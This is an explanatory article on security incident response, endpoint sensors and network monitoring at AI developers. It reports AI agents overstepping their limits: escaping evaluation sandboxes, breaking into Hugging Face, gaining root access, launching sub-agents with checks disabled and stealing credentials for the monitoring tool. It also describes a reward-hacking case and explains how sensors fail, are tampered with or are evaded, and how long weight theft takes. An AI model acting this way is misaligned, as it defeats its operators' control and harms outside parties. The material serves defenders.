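# Security incident response and endpoint detection at AI developers

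## What AI developers protect, and how detection and response work

Security incident response is the work of finding an intruder in an organisation's computer systems, stopping them, repairing the damage and informing the people affected. Endpoint detection is the part of this work done on individual machines. An endpoint is any machine that runs code, such as a laptop, a server, a virtual machine or one node of a training cluster, and sensors on it record what users and programs do there. Banks and hospitals use the same kinds of systems, but companies that train the most capable AI models (frontier models), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, differ in what an intruder can take and who the intruder may be. Their most valuable asset is a set of files that anyone with a copy can use. Some of their AI agents, programs in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools and little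 supervision, have broken into other organisations' systems.

### Weights and the machines that hold them

These files are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The US research organisation RAND made the case for guarding them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Producing weights takes large amounts of data, computing power and expertise. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Using a stolen copy takes far less, because the thief needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure the numbers fit into), which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also escapes the developer's filters and monitoring.

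Copies of the weights exist in several parts of a developer's network, and an intruder can try to reach them through several others. Staff laptops hold email, code and login tokens, which are small files that prove a user has already signed in to a service. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers' own hardware still sometimes stores weights too, and expected developers to confine them to data centres over time.

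Code repositories hold the programs that train and run models, and many of the methods that improve training. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* treats those methods as a separate asset that is harder to contain, because they are also found in documents, messages and people's memories. Some can leak in a short conversation, which sensors on a file store won't record.

Research and training clusters are large groups of machines with the specialised chips that models need. A training run periodically saves the model's weights as checkpoints, so one model produces many copies, and researchers make more when they adapt a trained model to a new purpose. RAND therefore included gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems among its urgent recommendations. A security team cannot monitor copies it does not know about. Inference servers run the finished models for customers over the internet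 and for the developer's own staff. These servers have to stay online, which limits how far the developer can isolate them.

Evaluation sandboxes are isolated environments in which developers test what a model can do. OpenAI described its own in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which it published after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each test run had its own container, a sealed-off software environment with a command line, a programming language and in some cases a browser. The network rules were outside the container. Agents got software packages from an internal mirror of the public package libraries, which ran on a product named Artifactory, so that no container had to contact those libraries itself. Many nominally separate runs shared this service and the credential for logging in to it.

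The systems to protect also include those of outside suppliers, namely cloud companies, software vendors and evaluation partners. Some customers run a model on their own premises, which RAND counts as a separate environment to protect, alongside training, research, internal use and public access.

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit between machines, but ordinarily not during use. Chips need the unencrypted numbers for their calculations, so any machine that trains or serves a model has to decrypt the weights and keep a readable copy in memory, where an intruder with full control of the machine can reach it. RAND recommended confidential computing, a set of hardware features that encrypt a running program's memory and isolate it from the rest of the machine, but noted that it is harder to put in place than the other urgent measures. The weights run to terabytes, and RAND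 expected their size to make an unauthorised copy easier to spot or prevent.

### Who the intruders are

Criminal groups steal for money, through extortion or resale. State intelligence services have more staff, more time and a supply of software flaws that nobody else knows about. RAND noted that most campaigns by attackers this capable last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Counts of known attacks therefore understate the threat. Insiders are employees or contractors who misuse their legitimate access, sometimes because someone has bribed or blackmailed them. Their logins are genuine, so a sensor designed to detect break-ins has little to detect.

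RAND's five security levels grade a system by the strongest attacker it could withstand:

- SL1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2: most professional attackers who look for easy targets and spend moderate effort on each.
- SL3: crime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, which in practice means state services.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

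Each level adds measures, including monitoring, to those of the level below. RAND based the scale on its synthesis of interviews with 32 experts, not on measured rates of successful break-ins, and the experts agreed less about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones. RAND says systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which turns the highest level into data-centre requirements, defines that level only as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" them. In 2024 RAND judged it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers.

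The attackers in these definitions are people and institutions, so a developer's own AI agent has no obvious place on the scale. Like an insider, it starts with access that the developer granted, but it can run in many copies at once, and the copies can share discoveries. It may also target something other than the weights. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into another company's systems to look for the answers to a test. OpenAI concluded that defenders should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or proceeds one step at a time.

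### One intrusion from start to finish

An invented example shows how the parts of detection and response work together. At nine on a Monday morning, malware on an engineer's laptop copies one of her login tokens.

Preventive measures already in place determine much of what the thief can do with the stolen token. The developer follows the principle of least privilege, so each account can reach only what its owner's work requires. The engineer's account cannot open the store that holds the flagship model, but it can open one store of research weights because she tests the model kept there. The thief doesn't need her password or second login factor, because the token proves that she has already passed both checks.

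The laptop runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity, flags suspicious behaviour and lets responders disconnect the machine remotely. The software records that an unfamiliar program has read the browser's stored logins, but nobody notices the entry because a large company's machines produce far more of these records, called telemetry, than people can read. On Tuesday afternoon the thief uses the token to enter a research server, and from there a second machine with access to the weight store. Security staff call this spread lateral movement. An intrusion detection system (IDS), which inspects network traffic or machine activity for signs of attack, records a connection between two machines that have never communicated before.

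All these records go into the SIEM (security information and event management) system, a central store where staff and automatic rules search and compare them. At three o'clock a rule matches the odd program on the laptop with a login from an unknown network and raises an alert. The alert could be false, since the engineer might be travelling, so the analyst on duty phones her. She is at her desk, and the analyst declares an incident, which means that responders judge the events to threaten systems or data and to call for action. Thirty hours have passed since the thief's first access, an interval called the dwell time. A decoy credential might have shortened it. This is a fake account, key or file that no legitimate user touches, so any use of it strongly suggests an intruder.

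The incident response team turns to containment, the steps that stop further harm. It isolates the laptop, cancels the token, suspends the account and blocks outbound network traffic (egress) from the weight store. The team has to judge how fast to act. Acting quickly limits exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of the network, but it can warn the thief before the team knows which other systems he has compromised, and it interrupts colleagues' experiments. Before wiping anything, the team saves logs and copies of the machines' memory and disks, which it will need to work out how much data left.

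In recovery, staff rebuild the affected machines from clean copies and rotate credentials, which means replacing every password, key and token the thief could have read so that stolen copies stop working. An AI developer is worse off than a bank here because it has no equivalent way to disable stolen weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Detecting a theft of weights is therefore most useful before the thief finishes copying them. While this work is under way, the developer may also have to inform the cloud supplier whose store the thief entered, a regulator or the police, and customers if the intrusion touched their data.

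Incident response is ordinary security practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on it since 1991, according to Nelson (2026), *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. The 2025 edition of that guidance, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, treats incident response as part of an organisation's whole security strategy.

An AI agent that is already inside the network complicates several steps of incident response. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on the problem with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants warned that the usual monitoring of networks, endpoints and identities may not capture an agent's unauthorised actions. Isolating one machine may not stop an agent that also works through other tools and connected services. Investigators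 may fail to reproduce an incident, because a model can produce different outputs under similar conditions. Participants also feared that agent failures would unfold faster than people could respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. These were practitioners' opinions, which the workshop did not test.

### The October 2026 practices

On October 16, 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance for incidents of this kind. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, but it says companies that deploy such agents may apply it too. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as stressing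 unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". That describes many tests of dangerous capabilities, in which developers switch off filters to learn the most a model can do.

The ten practices fall into five stages, close to those of the invented case:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls on agents<br>2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and protection of the monitors themselves |
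| Respond | 5. Collection, retention and analysis of evidence<br>6. Mitigation and shutdown |
| Recover | 7. Verified and stronger containment before agents restart |
| Report | 8. Coordination with affected parties<br>9. Notice to government<br>10. Information for the public |

All ten practices are voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST presented them as progress on a recommendation in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan that the agency incorporate AI incidents into existing response doctrine. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become the benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, and expect the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. They cite no court or insurer that has used the document this way yet.

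The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI, because of an executive order of September 29, 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, tells federal agencies to replace the older term in official documents and gives the new one the meaning US law already gives "artificial intelligence". It also calls for a proposed new legal definition within 60 days, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes. In the AI safety literature, "superintelligence" usually means a system far beyond human ability, but the October document does not describe the agents it covers that way.

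### Incidents with an AI as the target, and incidents with an AI as the source

In US law and NIST's older guidance, a cybersecurity incident is roughly an event that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that breaches security rules. The system is the target, and it can be an AI system, as when an outsider steals a model's weights. The October document adds the "SI control incident", or control incident for short, in which the AI system is the source. One or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator set, whether those limits define the task or keep humans in charge. No outside party has to suffer harm. The agencies call an event a near-miss if it stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

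One event can be both a security incident and a control incident, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers without anyone directing it to. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery against its limits without compromising any computer causes only a control incident.

"Uninstructed" here means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. This excludes actions caused by a deliberate backdoor in the model or by prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text, for example on a web page, that an agent reads and follows as an order. In both cases the agent carries out an adversary's instruction, much as the stolen token serves the attacker in the invented case, so the agencies do not treat its actions as the primary cause of a control incident. After an injection, defenders look for the attacker and the channel that carried the text,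 whereas after an uninstructed action the developer has to examine how it trained the model and set up the task.

Responders seldom know at first which of these they face. An agent that contacts a forbidden server leaves much the same network records whether or not it was following a hidden instruction, so responders may have to investigate before they can classify the incident.

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga raised a different objection in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He considers the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot for the companies that agents may harm. The gap is smaller than he suggests, because an injection attack is still a cybersecurity incident under NIST's existing guidance. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to revise that guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly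 another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

His complaint about the audience is stronger. By his count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, and none of the victims he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Developers following the practices would notify such parties, but the practices include little guidance on how those parties can defend themselves.

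The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skill, with some safeguards off and in sandboxes meant to have no internet access. By OpenAI's account, agents had used the shared package service as an improvised message board since May, and from July 8 they exploited it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Using credentials they found exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's infrastructure, they compromised part of its production systems between July 11 and 13, ran code on 41 server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI had received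 earlier warnings. After an alert on June 27, on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop. On July 5 responders shut down the package service after finding that agents had taken it over, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on July 16. An alert on July 19 about activity inside OpenAI's own network led responders to discover the connection the next day. OpenAI informed Hugging Face and began containment that day, and made its role public on July 21. This is OpenAI's own account, though it engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings and worked with two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, on an independent review of the agents' behaviour. Under the October definition, which requires no outside victim, the agents' takeover of the package service in late June would have counted as a control incident.

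## Sensors on laptops, servers and training machines

Human thieves and AI agents both have to run programs on a machine before they can take anything from it. EDR software records those programs, so it often holds the earliest evidence of an intrusion. Vendors designed it for office computers, where people do fairly predictable work, so it works well on an AI developer's laptops but less well on its training and evaluation machines.

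### How an EDR sensor works

An administrator installs a small program, the sensor, on each machine. Security vendors usually call this program an agent, which has nothing to do with AI agents. It records four main kinds of event:

- **Processes.** A process is a running program. The record gives the program's file, a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents), the exact command, the user account and the process that started it.
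- **Files.** The sensor records when programs create, change or delete files. It usually records reads only for sensitive files, because a busy machine reads thousands of files a second.
- **Connections.** The record shows which process contacted which address and how much data it sent.
- **Logins.** The record shows which account logged in, from where, and whether it then gained extra rights.

Ordinary programs cannot monitor one another, so the sensor relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to start a program, open a file or send data. On Windows, sensor makers install software called a driver inside the kernel. The driver registers callbacks, functions that the kernel runs whenever a certain event occurs, such as the start of a process. For some events, the kernel waits for the callback to finish, so the driver can block the action as well as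 record it. On Macs, Apple supplies similar events to programs outside the kernel.

Most servers and training clusters run Linux, where a mechanism called eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel and attach them to chosen points, such as the start of a new process. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and will access only memory it is allowed to use, which makes a crash much less likely than with a driver. The eBPF program passes its records to the rest of the sensor, which runs as an ordinary process and forwards them to a central server.

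A single record rarely proves anything, so the sensor or its server links each process to the one that started it, and behavioural rules check the resulting process tree for suspicious patterns. Elastic, which sells EDR software, listed many such rules after the Hugging Face intrusion. Several apply when a service that processes uploaded data suddenly starts a command shell or a download tool. The service and the program it starts may both be legitimate, but the service seldom has a reason to start that program. The user account would not identify the intruder, because the commands run under the service's own account.

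Elastic replayed the intrusion with mock data, based on public accounts. It does not claim complete coverage, and its list of rules is better evidence of which rules exist than of what they would have caught at Hugging Face.

When a rule matches, the sensor can raise an alert or block the action. A responder can then use the sensor's central console to block all of the machine's network connections except the one to the console, which cuts off the intruder and lets the responder keep investigating. The responder can also stop a process and any processes it started, copy a suspicious file for study, or search every other machine for a file with the same hash.

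### Antivirus signatures and allowlists

Older antivirus software compares each file with a list of signatures, which are hashes or patterns of bytes taken from known malware. The comparison takes little computing power, produces few false alarms, and can stop a file before it runs, but it misses malware that nobody has catalogued. EDR analyses behaviour, so it can flag a program that no one has seen before or a legitimate program that is being misused. However, it produces more false alarms, and some of its rules can match only after the program has started to do harm. Most commercial products now combine the two methods.

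Allowlisting lets a machine run only approved programs, which it recognises by their hash or the publisher's digital signature, so it can block malware that defenders have never seen. Staff need approval for each new tool, which is most inconvenient for programmers because they create new programs all day. Approving a program also doesn't restrict what people do with it. If a company approves the Python interpreter, which researchers can hardly work without, the approval by itself doesn't limit which scripts Python runs. An allowlist therefore complements EDR rather than replacing it.

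In May 2025, Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 protections, which it applies to models that could give meaningful help with its priority threats, such as producing biological weapons. The report lists employee devices first among six routes by which attackers might reach model weights. Anthropic said that its allowlist for binaries (compiled program files), together with EDR software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". It also planned to reduce exceptions and bypasses across its controls.

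Anthropic used stronger wording in its February 2026 Risk Report, writing that only pre-approved software can run on employee devices and that this can block unauthorised code however it arrives. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved can log in to systems that contain weights, so a researcher's unmonitored home computer should not be able to reach those systems. The protections as a whole still do not cover the most difficult attackers: state programmes that target the company specifically, and insiders with standing access to systems that process weights.

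The August 2026 Risk Report again lists binary allowlisting among ten controls, according to a blog summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether allowlisting has important exceptions.

### A compromised package on a researcher's laptop

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker compromises something the target already trusts, often a software package. A modern program may depend on hundreds of packages, which programmers download from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python.

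Suppose that an attacker has taken over a popular charting package and published a malicious version. A researcher installs it at 10:02. Her laptop also holds a file in which her cloud provider's command-line tool stores access keys. The EDR sensor produces these records:

| Time | Record | How an analyst would read it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | The researcher's terminal starts the package manager | Normal; she does this most days |
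| 10:02:13 | The package manager downloads the package from the public registry | Normal |
| 10:02:17 | The package manager starts the package's setup script | Normal; many packages have one |
| 10:02:18 | The script creates a new program in a temporary folder and starts it | Unusual, though some honest packages do it |
| 10:02:19 | The new program opens the file of cloud keys | Suspicious; a charting package has no use for them |
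| 10:02:20 | The new program sends four kilobytes to an address that no company machine has contacted before | Suspicious, and worse after the previous record |

Antivirus software finds no match, because the malware is an hour old. An allowlist would stop the new program at 10:02:18. On a laptop without one, a behavioural rule matches at 10:02:19. It raises an alert when any program that a package manager started, directly or indirectly, opens a file of saved credentials, unless the program is the cloud provider's own tool. The rule does not depend on the malware's name or hash. Elastic supplies rules of this kind, including one for programs in suspicious folders that open cloud credential files and one for newly created programs that look up internet addresses.

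If the rule is set to block, the program never reads the keys. If it is set only to alert, the keys leave the laptop one second later, before any analyst could open the alert. Isolating the laptop then protects whatever else is on it, but the stolen keys work from anywhere until someone cancels them in the cloud account.

Companies leave many rules in alert-only mode because deployment scripts and other legitimate tools read the files these rules monitor, and blocking those tools would interrupt work. Elastic advises against exempting AI coding assistants altogether, and recommends keeping alerts for credential theft on even when an approved assistant started the process.

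Coding agents issue many of the commands on staff machines at AI developers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that most of its employees who used Claude Code, its coding agent, automatically approved code changes and simple commands. A command may therefore appear under an employee's account without anyone having read it.

### The TanStack compromise at OpenAI

An attack much like the invented one reached OpenAI in May 2026 through TanStack, a collection of open-source libraries for building web applications. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the hacking group TeamPCP exploited weaknesses in TanStack's publishing process on May 11 and released 84 malicious files across 42 packages. A coordinated campaign compromised more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI that day and infected developers' machines with a worm called Shai-Hulud.

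The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* explains that the attackers' code took over the machine building TanStack's release, so the malicious packages came out of the project's own pipeline. The attackers therefore did not need a stolen npm password, and a programmer who checked only that a package came from the real publisher would have found nothing wrong.

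OpenAI disclosed on May 13 that the attack had affected it. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware infected two employee devices, entered some of the internal source-code repositories those employees could open, and copied out what the company calls "limited credential material". OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property, or that anyone had misused the stolen credentials. An outside forensics firm worked on the investigation, but the published account is OpenAI's own.

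The company isolated the affected machines and accounts, ended the users' login sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. The most burdensome part of the repair involved signing certificates, which let a phone or computer verify that an app comes from OpenAI. The affected repositories contained certificates for iOS, macOS and Windows, and OpenAI's list of affected signing keys also includes Android. A thief with a working certificate could try to pass off malware as an OpenAI app.

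Because two laptops had been infected, OpenAI re-signed its apps and told all Mac users to update by June 12, when it would revoke the old certificate. Revoking it immediately could have stopped existing users from downloading apps with the old signature or opening them for the first time. In the meantime, OpenAI worked with platform providers to block new notarisations, the approvals macOS checks for before opening downloaded software. It also reviewed past notarisations and found no unexpected software among them.

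OpenAI said the two laptops were vulnerable because they had not yet received stricter package manager settings, which it had begun introducing after an earlier supply-chain attack it calls the Axios incident. One of these settings, `minimumReleaseAge`, stops a package manager from installing versions published too recently, which gives the community time to discover malware. OpenAI says the new settings would have prevented the download.

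OpenAI wrote that it acted "upon identification of the malicious activity", but didn't say whether a sensor, a rule or an outside warning led to that identification. The attack began on May 11 and OpenAI published its account on May 13, so the malware went undetected for at most about two days. The case is good evidence that partial coverage leaves a company exposed, but it doesn't show whether EDR caught the malware.

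### What changes on training and evaluation machines

Detection rules for laptops are based on roughly what a person does at work. But on the machines that train and test models, much of the activity comes from models, and software creates and deletes working environments within minutes.

Containers on one machine share a kernel, so a single sensor on the host can use eBPF to record processes in all of them. The sensor has to label each record with the container and run that produced it, or the record is nearly useless. A container's files usually disappear with the container, so an analyst who opens an alert an hour later may have only what the sensor sent elsewhere. The volume of records is also large. Elastic notes that short-lived sandboxes multiply the number of distinct processes and files, and Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruding agents over roughly five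 days.

After the July incident, OpenAI began to require virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes it harder for code to escape to the host but also hides the processes inside from a sensor on the host. A developer can install a second sensor inside the virtual machine, where a model might tamper with it, or monitor the machine's network traffic and resource use from outside. OpenAI has not said which approach it uses.

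Tampering with sensors is a realistic concern. On July 9, two of OpenAI's agents separately gained root access (full administrative control) on the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. On July 19, agents in a container gained root on the machine running it. An intruder with root can interfere with anything on the machine, including its sensor, so the sensor's records are safest once they reach a central store that the machine cannot alter.

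The uniformity of large training clusters helps defenders. Thousands of nodes may run the same few programs for weeks, so a program that runs on only one node stands out. Activity on evaluation machines is less regular because each run can take a different course.

Sensors also slow the machines they run on, and a training run magnifies the effect. In the usual design, the chips exchange results after each step and wait for the slowest one, so a delay on one node can hold up the whole run. On a cluster of 10,000 chips, a slowdown of 1 per cent wastes as much computing power as 100 idle chips. That percentage is an illustration, and the real slowdown depends on what the sensor records. Operators can reduce it by recording process starts and logins and skipping most file reads, but they then lose the record that exposed the thief in the laptop example.

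Allowlisting works poorly on these machines. A model learning to program writes and runs huge numbers of new, small programs. A list of approved hashes would block all of them, while approving the interpreter would let any of them run. Developers therefore rely more on restricting what each program has access to, such as the files in its container and the systems it can reach. Rules that flag new or rare programs are also of little use.

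Some of the strange behaviour is still important. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and make the post show a particular update time, which the site gave it no way to set. The agent discovered that its browser ran with root privileges and used them to give itself root access. It then changed the time, and the training system rewarded it.

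This sequence would justify an urgent investigation on an employee's laptop, but in training it looked like another odd solution to a badly designed task. OpenAI later reviewed the model's written reasoning and found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face intrusion. If responders had dismissed each event as noise, they would have missed the increase.

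Cybersecurity evaluations are even harder for a sensor to monitor, because they require an attack. ExploitGym, the test in which the intrusion began, has 898 tasks in which an agent must write a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. A rule against exploitation would trigger an alert every time an agent succeeded. An agent may break into its assigned target but not into the host, a shared service or another agent's container, so a useful rule must account for the limits of the test. OpenAI's responders traced network scanning to an ExploitGym run in June, but knowing the source did not establish that the test permitted the scanning.

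Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to give their monitor a description of what each exercise permits, and to have it alert a person and end the run if the model goes beyond that. Anthropic built its own classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious, to check commands before the machine runs them. Developers have reason to use both this kind of monitor and an EDR sensor. The monitor can use the context of the test and sometimes the tested model's reasoning, which the sensor lacks. The sensor can record what a program did once the command ran, including effects that were not apparent from the command.

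Both companies say they are adding sensors to research machines. In August 2026 OpenAI announced additional host-level sensors to detect unusual workloads, privilege escalation (a program gaining rights it should not have) and other suspicious behaviour. It is also setting a common baseline of monitoring across its research environments and adding automated probes that regularly test whether the controls work. The plan does not give the number of machines or a completion date. The decisive alert of July 19 concerned unusual calls to identity services, which control what accounts may do. OpenAI has not said whether the affected machines lacked host sensors or had sensors that raised no alarm.

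In February 2026, Anthropic said it monitored its servers and endpoints with a mix of its own systems and vendors' products. These were mainly meant to catch outside attackers and malicious employees, and the company said only that they "may limit" the actions of a misaligned model. In April it began a company-wide security effort that included more host-level observability, so that it could see unexpected behaviour on its infrastructure as it happened.

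### Blind spots

Sensors only record activity on machines where they are installed. At an AI developer, the gaps can include newly built clusters, suppliers' servers and the systems of outside evaluators. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems from a third-party test environment. It later wrote that its security effort had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

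Monitoring can have gaps on the most sensitive internal systems too. ai.rud.is recounts a case from Anthropic's August report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI. Old instructions caused the agent to launch sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and staff learned about them only after one deleted a large number of jobs.

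Anthropic believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record of the agent's activity to confirm this. That record would not necessarily have come from EDR, but an endpoint sensor could have filled part of the gap, since Elastic offers a rule for AI command-line tools started with permission checks off. Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass. Its after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use on sensitive clusters.

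Sensors also miss attacks on machines where they do run. In 2021 George Karantzas and Constantinos Patsakis tested leading EDR products against several simulated attacks of the kind that advanced groups use, and the products failed to prevent or log most of them. MITRE, a US non-profit, regularly tests vendors' products against simulated attacks based on those of known hacking groups. It publishes what each product detected at each step but does not rank the products, so vendors can choose the figures that flatter them. These tests used ordinary company computers, and the 2021 products have changed since, so the results are weak evidence of how well a sensor would perform on a training cluster.

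### Crashes and stolen sensor credentials

The privileges a sensor needs to do its job also make its errors more damaging. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its sensors on Windows machines. The file made the sensor look for a 21st input value when its code supplied only 20, so the sensor read past the end of the list. Because this part of the sensor ran inside the kernel, the error crashed Windows as well.

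CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then the file had crashed about 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Many crashed again at every restart, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

The fault did not affect Linux, and the kernel's checks on eBPF programs make a similar crash less likely there, though errors in the kernel or the rest of the sensor could still cause one. A cluster of identical nodes is particularly vulnerable to a bad update, because whatever crashes one node will probably crash the others. Operators usually update a small group of machines first and wait before updating the rest. The remaining nodes lack the newest detection rules during the wait, so operators have to weigh the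 risk of an outage against the risk of missing an attack.

An intruder may also target the monitoring system. On July 19, 2026, while OpenAI was still investigating the alert that would lead it to the Hugging Face intrusion, agents stole login tokens from a machine they had compromised. They used these and other cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from the company's cloud-hosted secrets store, a central service for passwords and keys. The secrets included sensor credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. The agents read these credentials at 14:43 UTC, two hours and forty minutes after the tool had raised the alert and almost three hours before responders began to stop the runs.

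The damage an intruder can do with such credentials depends on the product. Some credentials only let a new machine register and send records, which could allow an intruder to add false ones. Others open the management console, where an intruder might read the collected records or turn sensors off. OpenAI has not said which kind the agents read, and its report describes no use of the credentials against the monitoring tool.

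OpenAI concluded that defenders should expect models to attack the systems that control them, and should add independent protections for those systems. For endpoint sensors, this means keeping their administrative credentials out of any store that a research workload can reach, and raising an alert when a sensor suddenly stops sending records.

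## Network monitoring and limits on outbound traffic

An intruder with full control of a machine may be able to stop its sensor from reporting, but anything they send to another machine still has to cross the network. Security teams therefore also collect records from network equipment, which the intruder may not control. These records are particularly useful to an AI developer because model weights are so large that copying them out should either produce noticeably heavy traffic or take a long time.

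### How network intrusion detection works

Data crosses a network in packets, small units that each carry a source address, a destination address and a piece of the content. A network intrusion detection system (IDS) receives copies of passing packets from a switch or a cloud provider's mirroring service and checks them against its rules. Because it works on copies, it can raise an alert but cannot stop the original packet. An intrusion prevention system applies similar rules in the path of the traffic and can drop packets, but a false match interrupts legitimate work.

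Network signatures work like antivirus signatures and have the same weakness against new attacks. A signature may match the bytes of a request that exploits a particular software flaw, or an address that a criminal group has used before. An analyst can tell at once why it matched. OpenAI's agents, however, exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service, so no signature for those flaws could have existed.

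Anomaly detection starts from a baseline of normal traffic. If a storage server has only sent data to internal machines, a connection from it to an outside address raises an alert. This method can catch a new attack, but research networks change constantly, so a new experiment can look like an intrusion. If an intruder is already active while the system builds its baseline, the system also treats the intruder's traffic as normal.

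Storing every packet would take enormous space, so most long-term network evidence consists of summaries. A flow record summarises one connection, listing the two addresses, the type of service, the start and end times, and the number of bytes sent each way, but not the content. In the invented case of the stolen login token, flow records would show when the thief first connected to the weight store and how much data the store sent back.

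Before a program connects to a website by name, it normally looks up the site's numerical address on a Domain Name System (DNS) server. DNS logs record which machine looked up which name. A lookup of a name that was registered only a day earlier, or that no other machine in the company has ever looked up, can reveal malware even if the connection then fails.

Most traffic is now encrypted, so an IDS usually cannot match signatures against the content. The addresses, times and volumes remain visible, as does the name of the site in many cases. Encryption barely changes the size of a file, so a terabyte of encrypted weights still produces about a terabyte of traffic. To inspect the content, a company can use an inspecting proxy, a server that decrypts outgoing traffic, checks it and encrypts it again before sending it on. The proxy handles readable passwords and messages, which makes it a target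 for attackers, and some programs will not connect through one.

### Incoming, outgoing and internal traffic

Incoming traffic includes attacks on public servers, such as malicious requests and attempts to guess passwords. Outgoing traffic includes stolen data and the connections malware uses to receive instructions. Internal traffic includes lateral movement, which a monitor at the network border cannot detect.

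Internal traffic is particularly hard for AI developers to monitor. Machines in a training cluster exchange data continuously and regularly copy checkpoints to storage, so a one-terabyte transfer is routine inside the network, though it would be alarming at the border. Many clusters also use fast connections that let one machine read another's memory without going through the operating system's kernel, and ordinary sensors record little of this traffic. Internal monitoring therefore depends less on volume than on which machines communicate and how. OpenAI's alert of June 27, for example, concerned a port sweep, in which a program tries many machines or services to see which respond.

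### How long a theft of weights takes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The shortest possible transfer time is this size divided by the connection speed. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, that is 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table repeats this calculation for slower connections and for three ways a thief could shorten the transfer.

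| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte by one route | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |
| The same model compressed to half a byte per parameter | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 46 days |
| A model with 30 billion parameters, at one byte each | 4 minutes | 40 minutes | 2.8 days |
| 1 terabyte by ten routes, each at the stated speed | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |

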